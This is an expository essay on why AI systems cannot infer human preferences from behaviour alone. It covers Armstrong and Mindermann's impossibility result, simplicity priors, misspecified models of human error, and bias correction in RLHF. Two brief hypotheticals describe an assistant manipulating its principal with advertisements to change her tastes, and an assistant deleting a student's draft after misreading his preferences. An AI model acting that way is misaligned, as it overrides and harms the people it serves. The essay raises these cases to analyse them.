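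Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. The result matters because it holds even if the assistant knows the principal's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, such as cake at €50 a slice or a warning from her doctor. This assistant could predict her perfectly, so it would learn nothing more by watching her, but it still wouldn't know what she wants.

Two milder ambiguities also affect reward inference. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the best choice unchanged, so it does no harm that an observer can't tell these versions apart from behaviour. Someone who visits a café every morning might come for the coffee or for the wifi, and an observer can find out by checking whether they still come when the wifi is down. The ambiguity about planners remains after every such test, because the habit planner already includes what the person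 does in each one.

Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour that a planner can produce. If she says that she loves cake, the perverse planner can explain this as her hating cake and saying whatever will bring her more of it. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares such statements to a dishonest politician's speech, from which a listener learns little by taking it literally.

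Economists met a similar problem when modelling choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three unknowns behind a person's policy: the reward function, the discount factor, and the person's beliefs about what each act leads to. Many combinations of these produce the same policy. A woman who eats cake may enjoy it enormously, care little about her future health, or believe that cake is harmless.

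### What the ignorance can cost

*Regret* is the reward lost by not following the best policy. Suppose an assistant serves the woman either cake or fruit for dinner each night, and the food she likes is worth 1 to her while the other is worth −1. Serving the wrong food loses 2, the largest possible loss. An assistant that always serves cake loses 2 a night if she hates cake, and one that always serves fruit loses 2 a night if she loves cake. Tossing a coin loses 1 a night on average in both cases, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

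Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from Everitt and colleagues, who proved it for an assistant that sees a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Let *R* and *b* be the reward function and policy that together produce the largest possible regret, *M*, and let *a* be the best policy for *R*. If the principal wants *R*, the assistant loses the difference between what *a* earns and what its own policy earns. If she wants the opposite, −*R*, then *b* is better than *a*, and the assistant loses at least the difference between what *b* and its own policy earn under −*R*. These two losses add up to at least *M*, so one of them must be at least half of *M*.

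This describes the worst case, and a person who thinks it absurd that the woman hates cake will expect to lose far less. But that person is relying on an opinion about planners that they could not have learned from her behaviour, whatever she did.

The loss can be greater still if the assistant can change the principal's behaviour. Suppose it shows her advertisements until she eats twice as much cake. In one decomposition of her behaviour, she is rationally pursuing a new taste for cake, while in another, the advertisements are overriding what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even an assistant that thinks the first reading very unlikely may prefer to manipulate her, if the new taste is easy enough to satisfy. They suggest treating an act as overriding her preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own policy serves her badly, but applying that test requires already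 knowing her reward function.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists also face data that fit endlessly many theories, and they choose among them partly by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this rule doesn't eliminate perverse planners.

Simplicity here means low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits usually have high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

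Now suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the woman would do is a million characters long. Applying a planner to its reward function reproduces her behaviour too, so no decomposition can be much shorter than a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann then build three decompositions out of the behaviour program itself, each only a few lines longer, and call them degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
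|---|---|---|
| Do what the behaviour program does | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Take the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the behaviour program does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Take the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the behaviour program does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

The planner that always picks the highest reward seemed like common sense for a single dinner. Applied to her whole life, it implies that she also wanted to miss the bus, lose her keys and burn the toast, because the reward function gives 1 to anything she does, so an assistant that accepted this explanation would never correct her.

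The sign-flipped decomposition is more dangerous. Start from a sensible explanation: she wants to stay healthy, likes cake a little, and gives in when she sees it. Turn the reward function upside down, so that she wants to be ill and mildly dislikes cake. Then add an instruction to the planner that turns every reward function upside down before it plans. In symbols, the new planner is −*p*, which Armstrong and Mindermann define by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), and so

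$$-p(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)$$

Reversing both what she wants and how she chooses leaves her behaviour the same. The two reversals take only a few characters to write, so simplicity barely distinguishes wanting health from wanting illness. An assistant that wrongly concluded she wanted illness would try to make her ill.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve this. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the habit planner, which runs about as fast as the behaviour program. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, fails because at least one of the two is very simple in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as one in which a woman wants nothing on weekdays and never makes a mistake at weekends.

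### How firm the simplicity result is

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the woman's behaviour is a single character and every other explanation is enormously long. Switching between any two languages changes an explanation's complexity by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the languages and can be arbitrarily large.

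Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which small operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list need only short programs. Ordinary programming languages easily meet this condition. But there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal. The theorem that every reward function fits the behaviour doesn't depend on this restriction.

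The remaining step in the argument, that a sensible explanation of behaviour is longer than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that human error has a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their behaviour would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it was for each person. People's judgements of what is rational also vary. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument.

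This evidence shows that a sensible explanation is complicated, but the woman's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain represents what she wants and then plans badly, the shortest program for her behaviour might have to contain both parts. The degenerate decompositions include that program, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. But a sensible explanation must also specify how large her error is in every situation, which the degenerate ones leave out, and centuries of work on rationality haven't produced a simple way to derive that from behaviour. The conjecture is therefore plausible but open. The sign-flipped explanation is about as short as the original whether or not the conjecture is true, so simplicity can't rule it out.

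### Looking inside the decision

An observer who could see how the principal decides would have more evidence than her behaviour provides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who holds a full house, a hand that almost always wins. Only four tens would beat her, and her opponent has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the betting. She may want his money and infer from the cards that he probably doesn't have four tens, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that he does. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

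An observer who knew her decision procedure could tell the two cases apart. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from his manner and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the observer knows which quantity in her head stands for her chance of winning, and since nothing in the brain is labelled, someone has to decide what each part represents.

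### Learning the planner under two assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a preference or an error, which it can't get from observation alone. They relate this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. People usually understand each other well enough, so they must already share many of these assumptions. The practical problem is to find a small set that lets an assistant infer the rest.

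Shah and colleagues tried two assumptions, and in both cases they also assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a person who always plans against their own preferences is consistent.

One assumption is that people are close to optimal. This favours the explanation that the doctoral student who missed the paper deadline wanted to submit on time but underestimated the work. Starting a month early is nearly a good plan for submitting on time, but a terrible plan for missing the deadline, which takes no work.

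Alternatively, the assistant may know what the person wants in some tasks. For example, a student running for a train wants to catch it. If the student often reaches the platform a minute late, the assistant can learn that they underestimate how long things take, and apply that to the paper. Without such knowledge, a wrong guess about the error can have strange results. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that attributes the student's late nights to a weakness for immediate pleasure. It might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

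The experiments tested the assumptions on simulated people walking around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, some gave in to temptation, some foresaw temptation and avoided it, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Others were overconfident about where a move would take them, and others were underconfident. Each of the six types also had a version that made random slips. A neural network stood in for the unknown planner, and every method learned from 8,000 demonstrations.

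When some of the people's aims were known, the network learned to plan from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. When the method instead assumed people were near-optimal, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the behaviour. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the available reward an assistant would collect if it planned with the inferred rewards.

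| What the method assumed about the person | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67% |
| Is noisily rational | 80% |
| Aims known in some tasks, planner learned | 90% |
| Close to optimal, planner learned | 86% |
| Nothing beyond consistent planning, planner learned | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. That method also predicted people's behaviour best. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, against 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning. Its inferred rewards scored the same for all twelve simulated people, as one would expect if those rewards had nothing to do with the person. An engineer who compared the methods by their predictions would have chosen the one that had learned nothing about what people wanted.

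Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the neural network was a poor planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning method recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, but their detailed results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. When the simulated person planned perfectly apart from random slips, the exact method fell to 9%, while both learned planners stayed near 91%.

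Both assumptions have difficulties. An assistant that assumes people are close to optimal can ignore perverse explanations, but it will also tend to mistake large errors for preferences, which is where the principal needs help most. Assuming that people's aims are known in some tasks requires somebody to choose the tasks, which is easy in clear cases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions a study that estimated people's driving skill from the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes researchers who recovered professional tennis servers' beliefs about their chances by assuming they want to win. But someone's errors about tennis may reveal little about their errors with cake, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

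In general, the less an observer assumes about how someone makes choices, the less it can learn from watching them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, it can identify the learner's favourite act in each situation but, in general, nothing about how the other acts compare. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can estimate the whole reward function and bound its error. But the paper notes that a perfectly noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every option, which people with limited time and knowledge don't.

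### Testing the principal instead of watching

An assistant could also interfere and see how the principal reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares watching with interfering when a person repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the outcomes.

A diner who mistakes 40% of bad meals for good ones will think a restaurant's meals are good 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time when they are good only half the time. An unbiased diner in a town where every restaurant really is as good as it seems to the first diner would make any given sequence of visits with the same probability as the first diner. An assistant that sees only the visits can do no better than a coin toss at telling the two diners apart, even after a thousand dinners. The proof assumes that the assistant does not know how good the meals are.

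Biechy and colleagues get a better result for confirmation bias, in which a person who expects a good meal is more likely to perceive one. The assistant arranges a run of bad meals at the diner's favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner eventually stops going, while one with a strong enough bias keeps going back. The researchers prove that, if the diner starts out confident enough, the assistant can calculate in advance a finite number of bad meals that makes the chance of a wrong verdict as small as desired.

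The test doesn't work for every bias. A diner who recognises all bad meals but overlooks some good ones would react to the bad run just as an unbiased diner would. The assistant also needs a description of confirmation bias beforehand, so the test only distinguishes between two planners that somebody has already written down. The test doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which applies even to an assistant that knows the outcome of every such experiment. It also requires the assistant to give someone bad dinners on purpose, which few principals would agree to.

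### How people interpret one another

People often recognise each other's mistakes, and philosophers of language have tried to explain how, since understanding a speaker raises the same problem. Siantonas (2023) traces one answer, the *principle of charity*, to a 1959 paper by N. L. Wilson. In Wilson's example, a man called Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a point of Latin grammar, and was married to Boudica, a queen in Britain. One man fits the first four statements and another fits the last. Under the principle, we choose the person who makes the most of Charles's statements true. That choice settles both that Charles means Julius Caesar and that he is wrong about the marriage.

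The American philosopher Donald Davidson applied charity to whole languages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that which sentences a person accepts depends on both what the words mean to them and what they believe, so an interpreter who knows neither cannot work out both from the sentences alone. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker reasons logically and believes what the interpreter would believe in their place. If a rabbit runs past and the speaker shouts "Gavagai!", the interpreter assumes that the speaker has seen it too. Davidson accepted that conflicting interpretations may still fit equally well.

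Assuming that people are mostly right is much like assuming that they are close to optimal, and it can go too far. The philosopher Richard Grandy instead proposed a *principle of humanity*, which Lander University's philosophy pages describe as the assumption that the other person's beliefs relate to reality much as ours do. This allows for mistakes we would make ourselves. A student who expects a paper to take two weeks is wrong, but most interpreters have made the same mistake, so the principle predicts it.

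Philosophers disagree about how much rationality an interpreter must assume. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, report Daniel Dennett's view that we can predict someone's actions from their beliefs and desires only if we suppose they draw logical conclusions. Stich (2011), in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, calls this view an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality", and argues elsewhere that we can describe any error we can imagine making ourselves.

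Thagard and Nisbett list five versions of charity, from never assuming in advance that people are irrational to never calling them irrational at all. They recommend the middle one, which allows calling people irrational only with a well-supported account of what they are doing instead. An assistant following this rule could attribute the student's delay to the planning fallacy, because psychologists have evidence for it. It could not explain the cake by supposing that the person plans against everything they want, since nobody has evidence that people do this. The rule separates these cases by relying on research into human error, which somebody also had to interpret.

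They also warn that assuming too much rationality makes people uncharitable, because if we think others always reason well, we will attribute the harm they do to selfishness or bad character. In terms of planners and reward functions, if we assume the planner is perfect, we must attribute all of the harm to the reward function.

Thagard and Nisbett admit that their rule is harder to apply to choices than to reasoning, since some hidden belief or desire might justify almost any choice. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects similarly to principles that interpret a person's acts as maximising their utility, because any behaviour would confirm them. Such a principle can guide an interpreter, but its fit with behaviour is no evidence that it is true.

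There may not even be a hidden fact about what a person prefers. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, a matter of fact inside the person that observers can make good guesses about. On the other, it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what the observer is interested in. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their errors, but it doesn't decide which view is right for preferences.

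### Teaching an assistant the shared assumptions

The principle of humanity works between people because they resemble each other. An assistant can't rely on asking what it would want in the principal's place, but it might learn from what people have written about each other. Armstrong considers how this could work. Designers label a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". These give the assistant a rough idea of what a preference is, so it can read psychology papers and novels as information about preferences. Without the labels, a psychology paper is only more behaviour, and an observer could predict that a psychologist would write it without learning anything about biases.

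It could also go badly, because biases don't form a single clear category. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste. Someone who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number behaves much like someone who pays more when it comes in a nice box, but most of us would call only the first a mistake. Other biases, such as hindsight bias, look quite different from anchoring. An assistant might sort the labelled examples correctly and then misjudge an unfamiliar case. Armstrong thinks greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the categories. He doesn't say which outcome is more likely, and that depends on how human minds are organised as well as on the assistant.

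### Who may call a choice a mistake

Economists faced the same question when they began giving policy advice about people who make mistakes. The traditional method treated whatever people chose as best for them. This fails when their choices depend on something trivial. Suppose the woman takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at eye level, and fruit when it puts fruit there. The manager can't tell from her choices where to put the cake.

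In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that avoids guessing at planners. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the woman chooses soup over both cake and fruit wherever the manager puts them, soup ranks highest, and cake and fruit stay unranked against each other. The method assumes little, but it gives no advice where people's choices are inconsistent.

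Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices made by someone who misunderstood the situation. Their example is American visitors to London who look left before crossing and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Nobody thinks the visitors want to be hit, but their behaviour alone doesn't show this. The judgement relies on evidence about attention and on a shared view of what pedestrians want.

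Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences, if one adds an assumption about what the person cares about. For example, someone who has just seen five tails in a row might prefer a bet that pays €10 on heads to one that pays €11 on tails. If they care only about the money, this is an error, because heads and tails are equally likely. Without that assumption, they might simply like heads. Assumptions of this kind are very safe for bets on coins but less safe for choices such as whether to eat cake.

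Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) make the most basic objection. They argue that this kind of economics pictures a person as an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that makes mistakes, and tries to work out what the inner agent wants. Psychology, they object, gives no reason to think such an agent exists. In their version of the cafeteria, a customer whose choice depends on the display need not have reasoned badly. He may feel like cake because he sees cake, and the same could happen to someone with perfect reasoning and attention. He may have no underlying preference that the display distorts.

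A common way to train language models is to have people compare pairs of answers and fit a reward function to their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such a reward function can produce useful behaviour without measuring anyone's welfare. To treat it as a measure of welfare, a developer needs a theory of how the choices relate to what people value. If Infante and colleagues are right, people may sometimes have no underlying preference for that theory to recover. In that case, an assistant that takes the cake off the counter is choosing the customer's dinner for him, whatever it believes about his errors.

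## How a right or wrong model of human error changes what is learned

An assistant can't learn from behaviour alone how its principal makes mistakes, so its designers have to assume a model of those mistakes, and they will get some of it wrong. Chan and colleagues described biases as changes to the Bellman equation. They found that modelling a bias correctly helped reward inference, but that mistaking it for noise could leave the assistant worse off than if it had never observed the person.

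### An experiment with simulated people

Chan and colleagues simulated the people in their experiment because scoring an assistant's guess about a person's reward function requires knowing the true one. With real participants, they would first have had to infer it, and every method of doing that already assumes something about the person's errors. They also couldn't have assigned each participant a single bias, because real people have several at once, including some that nobody has described yet.

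The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem had 10 situations with two possible actions in each, and every action led by chance to one of two situations. Leaving any of three situations gave a reward, and each of these rewards had four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The assistant watched a demonstration of 3, 15 or 30 steps and then updated its probabilities for all 64. The problems were small enough to calculate these exactly, so approximation error couldn't explain a bad result.

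The score was the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the assistant finally gives to the true reward function. An assistant that is certain of the true function scores 0, and one that gives all 64 candidates the same probability scores 4.16. The score has no upper limit, so an assistant that has become confident in a false reward function can score far worse than one that has learned nothing.

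When the assistant used the correct model of the bias, all but one kind of biased person revealed more than a perfect planner did, at some strength of the bias. The exception was the person who compresses gains and exaggerates losses. The advantage grew with the length of the demonstration. At 30 steps, a strong optimist was the most informative, followed by a person who treated likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable (the reverse of the illusion of control), and then a noisily rational person with β = 10.

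### Why a mistake can be informative

A traveller can take a direct train and arrive during a wedding dinner, or risk a connection that holds 60% of the time and reach the ceremony, which is worth 10 to them. The assistant doesn't know whether the dinner is worth 6.5 or 9 to them. A perfect planner takes the direct train in both cases, because the connection is worth only 6 on average, so the assistant learns nothing from the choice. An optimist who thinks the connection holds 80% of the time values it at 8. They risk it if the dinner is worth 6.5 and take the direct train if it is worth 9, so an assistant that knows about their optimism can tell from one choice how much they value the dinner.

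The advantage depends on what the assistant needs to find out. If the candidates were 3 and 6.5, the perfect planner's ticket would show which was correct, but the optimist's would not, because the optimist would gamble either way.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wants to move into the right lane, where there are two slower cars, while maintaining speed. The assistant has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot about speed, but merges normally if they care less.

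| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (1.386 means nothing learned) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The assistant learned almost nothing from the far-sighted driver. In this experiment it knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned, which it could hardly know about a stranger on a real road.

Suppose a person chooses between an act worth some unknown positive whole number and an act worth 0. A perfect planner always takes the first act, whether it is worth 1 or 100, so their choices don't reveal its value. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. An assistant that watches for long enough can therefore infer the value from how often the person errs. If circumstances later change, for instance because the first act starts to fail half the time or to have a price, the assistant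 needs to know that value and can't simply copy the person.

### Why a wrong model can be worse than no model

The same biases mislead the assistant if it treats them as noise. Suppose the dinner is worth either 3 or 6.5, the assistant thinks both equally likely, and the true value is 6.5. The optimist buys the connecting ticket. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality with β = 10 calculates that someone who valued the dinner at 6.5 would do this less than 1% of the time, while someone who valued it at 3 almost certainly would. The probability it assigns to the true value falls from 50% to 0.7%, and its log loss rises from 0.69 to 5.0.

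The assistant then books the wrong train. If the next connection holds only 45% of the time, taking it is worth 4.5, and the assistant does so because it now values the dinner at about 3. An assistant that had ignored the first ticket would still value the dinner at 4.75 on average and would correctly book the direct train.

Chan and colleagues found that, across their random problems, assuming noisy rationality about a person with some other bias hurt reward inference much more than the differences between biases did. In some cases the assistant would have done better to ignore the demonstration and keep its prior. In one grid, a person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby small reward and missed a larger one beyond it, so the assistant concluded that the near reward couldn't be much smaller than the far one.

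An imperfect model of human error could still help, though. In many cases, an assistant that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did much better than one that assumed the errors were random. An assistant could also do better despite some mistakes about the type, as when it thought a short-sighted person discounted the future heavily but the person actually stopped planning after a few steps.

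It is unclear how far these results apply to real people. Each simulated person had one bias from a known list, at a constant strength, and the assistant always had a model of that bias or a closely related one. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating tasks to a robot, which would make their aims easier to infer, but they leave testing this with people to later work. The short-sighted driver was informative because it would go off the road, so I expect some demonstrations would need a simulator.

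### How far behaviour can stray from the model

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used proofs to study when the reward function an assistant learns is guaranteed to match the true one. They assumed an assistant that has observed the principal long enough to know their whole policy, and that picks a reward function that would produce this policy if its model of the principal were right. In a weak match, both reward functions have the same best policies. In a strong match, both rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy isn't available.

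An assistant that assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed a weak match if the principal takes the best act more often than any other and takes every act at least occasionally, whatever the pattern of errors among the worse acts. A strong match is guaranteed only if the principal is noisily rational and the assistant is wrong about nothing except β. An assistant that assumes perfect planning is guaranteed neither match if the principal departs from that model at all.

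The weak guarantee covers many people, but not those who usually choose worse than they could, such as the smoker who wants to quit but smokes on most days, or the optimist who takes the connection every time the dinner is worth 6.5.

Skalse and Abate also showed that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, or a wrong assumption about what the principal's acts lead to. Some reward functions produce identical behaviour under one discount factor and different behaviour under another. Suppose an assistant assumes that the principal discounts by 0.95 a month, and one possible reward function gives 950 for buying a boat and subtracts 50 for every later month of owning it. At 0.95 the two cancel. Someone with this reward function would act just like someone with no interest in boats, so the assistant cannot tell them apart from behaviour. But if the true factor is 0.94, the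 later penalties add up to only 783, and buying the boat has a net reward of 167. An assistant that had settled on this reward function and later planned with the right discount factor would buy a boat for someone who never wanted one.

Multiplying both amounts by ten multiplies the error by ten, so even a tiny mistake about the discount factor can have a large effect. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct factor would give a nearly correct reward function, but they left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they used a measure of distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when both rank all policies the same way. They concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

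Designers can partly protect against a wrong model of human error by limiting which reward functions the assistant considers. If the assistant knows that the principal has a single goal, such as reaching one place, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because the principal has nothing to trade off over time.

### Whether small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) began with a discouraging proof in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but came to a more hopeful conclusion. They measured how wrong the human model was by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour. This is roughly how much less likely the model makes the person's choices than an exact description would, averaged over those choices on a logarithmic scale.

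The discouraging proof concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward function the assistant will still get badly wrong. This person departs from the model only very close to the angles that appear in the demonstrations. If the assistant saw 12.3 degrees, the person is far more likely than the model predicts to steer within a tiny fraction of a degree of 12.3, but only under certain reward functions. These bands are so narrow that they hardly affect overall behaviour, yet all the assistant's data lie inside them. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems right.

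They then proved that the error stays in proportion if the choice probabilities depend smoothly on the reward function, in a sense called *strong log-concavity*:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred and true reward weights. The right side is the model's average error over the situations the person visits, and *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition means that if an option becomes less attractive as some reward grows, it doesn't become attractive again as that reward grows further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

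Hong and colleagues also derived a bound on the model error that short-sightedness can cause, but it can be very loose. If a person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.98 and the assistant assumes 0.99, with four possible actions and rewards no larger than 1, the bound permits a divergence of up to 400. A model that assumed the person chose among the four actions at random could never be off by more than 1.39. The bound therefore guarantees nothing useful in this case, whatever the error is in practice.

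The experiments are therefore the better evidence. In simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily, without jumps, as the error in the model of the human grew. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the assistant a series of models, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the program that imitated the players. The closer the model was to the human players, the better the assistant inferred where the pad was.

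These intermediate models were all mixtures of the perfect pilot and the true answer, but a designer guessing about human error may go wrong in some other direction. The assistant also had only one unknown to find, the pad's horizontal position, so a reward function like the one about the boat could not arise. Skalse and Abate criticise the theory on related grounds. It assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and its measure of distance is misleading. Doubling every reward counts as a large change even though it doesn't affect what someone wants, while reversing very small rewards counts as a small change even though it completely alters what they want. I read the two sets of results as compatible. Small errors in the human model seem fairly harmless if the assistant already knows most of what the principal wants, and can be serious if it doesn't.

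### Biased judgements in the training of language models

Developers who train language models on people's comparisons of answers usually assume noisy rationality with one β for every rater and every question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried giving each comparison its own β. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

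In one puzzle, a woman called Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If raters prefer the wrong answer, a model trained on their preferences will learn to give it.

Horter and colleagues ask a second language model, the judge, to estimate the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They convert it into a rationality parameter for that comparison:

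$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tau-D)}}$$

The threshold τ is the value of *D* at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply β falls. With the settings used for the larger of two datasets, *k* = 30 and τ = 0.4, a choice with *D* = 0.2 has a β of nearly 1, one with *D* = 0.5 has a β of 0.05, and one with *D* = 0.6 has a β of 0.002. A choice with a β near zero has almost no effect on training.

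Suppose three of four raters prefer the wrong answer about Linda. If all four are assigned the same β, the best-fitting rewards favor the wrong answer for any positive β. If the rater who chose correctly is assigned a β of 1 and the other three 0.05, the correct answer's reward is higher by about 2.4. The fitted rewards can therefore favor a minority's answer, provided whoever assigns the β values can tell which raters are in that minority.

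Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions written to provoke biases. For each question, they paired the correct or least biased answer with a biased one and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

| | BRU dataset | CogBias dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 205 | About 29,000 |
| Kinds of bias | 8 | 29 |
| Judge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
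| Pairs in which the judge spots the biased answer | 98% | 82% |
| Correct answers before this training | About 41% | 42.4% |
| Correct answers after training with β fixed at 1 | About 10% | Under 2% |
| Correct answers after training with adjusted β | 49.2% | 67.6% |

Training with a fixed β left the models much worse than no training, as one would expect from Chan and colleagues' second result. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did no better. The adjusted method's improvement over the untrained model is solid on CogBias but could be chance on BRU, where the test had only 21 questions. With five biased labels to every correct one, the adjusted method still reached 53.5% on CogBias. It also barely changed the model's score on a separate truthfulness test.

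On BRU, Horter and colleagues adjusted β by the question alone, which is close to distrusting every answer to a tricky question. The model did no better than with a fixed β. A rater who gets the Linda puzzle right is especially informative, but this method discounts that rater's answer along with the wrong ones.

### Who decides which judgements are biased

In these experiments, probability theory settles the correct answer to the Linda problem. For the smaller dataset, a psychologist and a medical data expert helped to write the questions. The training method also depends on human decisions. Horter and colleagues chose *k* and τ to separate correct from biased choices as well as possible on a validation set. For CogBias, they also checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts for any bias where they were backwards. These labels serve as the normative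 assumptions that, by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, no amount of rating data can supply.

After that, the judge decides alone. The model's answers improved by more than 80 points on each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised over 85% of the time. They improved by at most one point on the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. A bias that the judge shares with the raters would presumably go uncorrected.

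Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model determine the truth against people's explicit feedback. They reply that they reinterpret only choices that long-running psychological experiments have shown to be less rational. This defence is fair for errors of probability but weaker for sunk cost, which is also on their list, because a person who finishes a dull course they have paid for may value finishing what they start. The raters are not asked about their reasons. A developer could show them the flagged comparisons and let them change or confirm their answers, which would at least separate the choices people would take back from those they stand by.

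The experiments also used no real raters. The researchers knew which labels were biased because they had added the bias themselves, but real preference data mixes errors with differences of taste. A judge that gave a low β to an unusual taste would remove it from the model without anyone noticing.

### Errors that come from limited attention

Some ratings are bad because the rater didn't look closely enough, not because of a bias in the familiar sense. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, two medical answers may look equally fluent although one gives a dangerous dose. If raters don't check the dose, they split about evenly, and the usual method treats the answers as about equally good.

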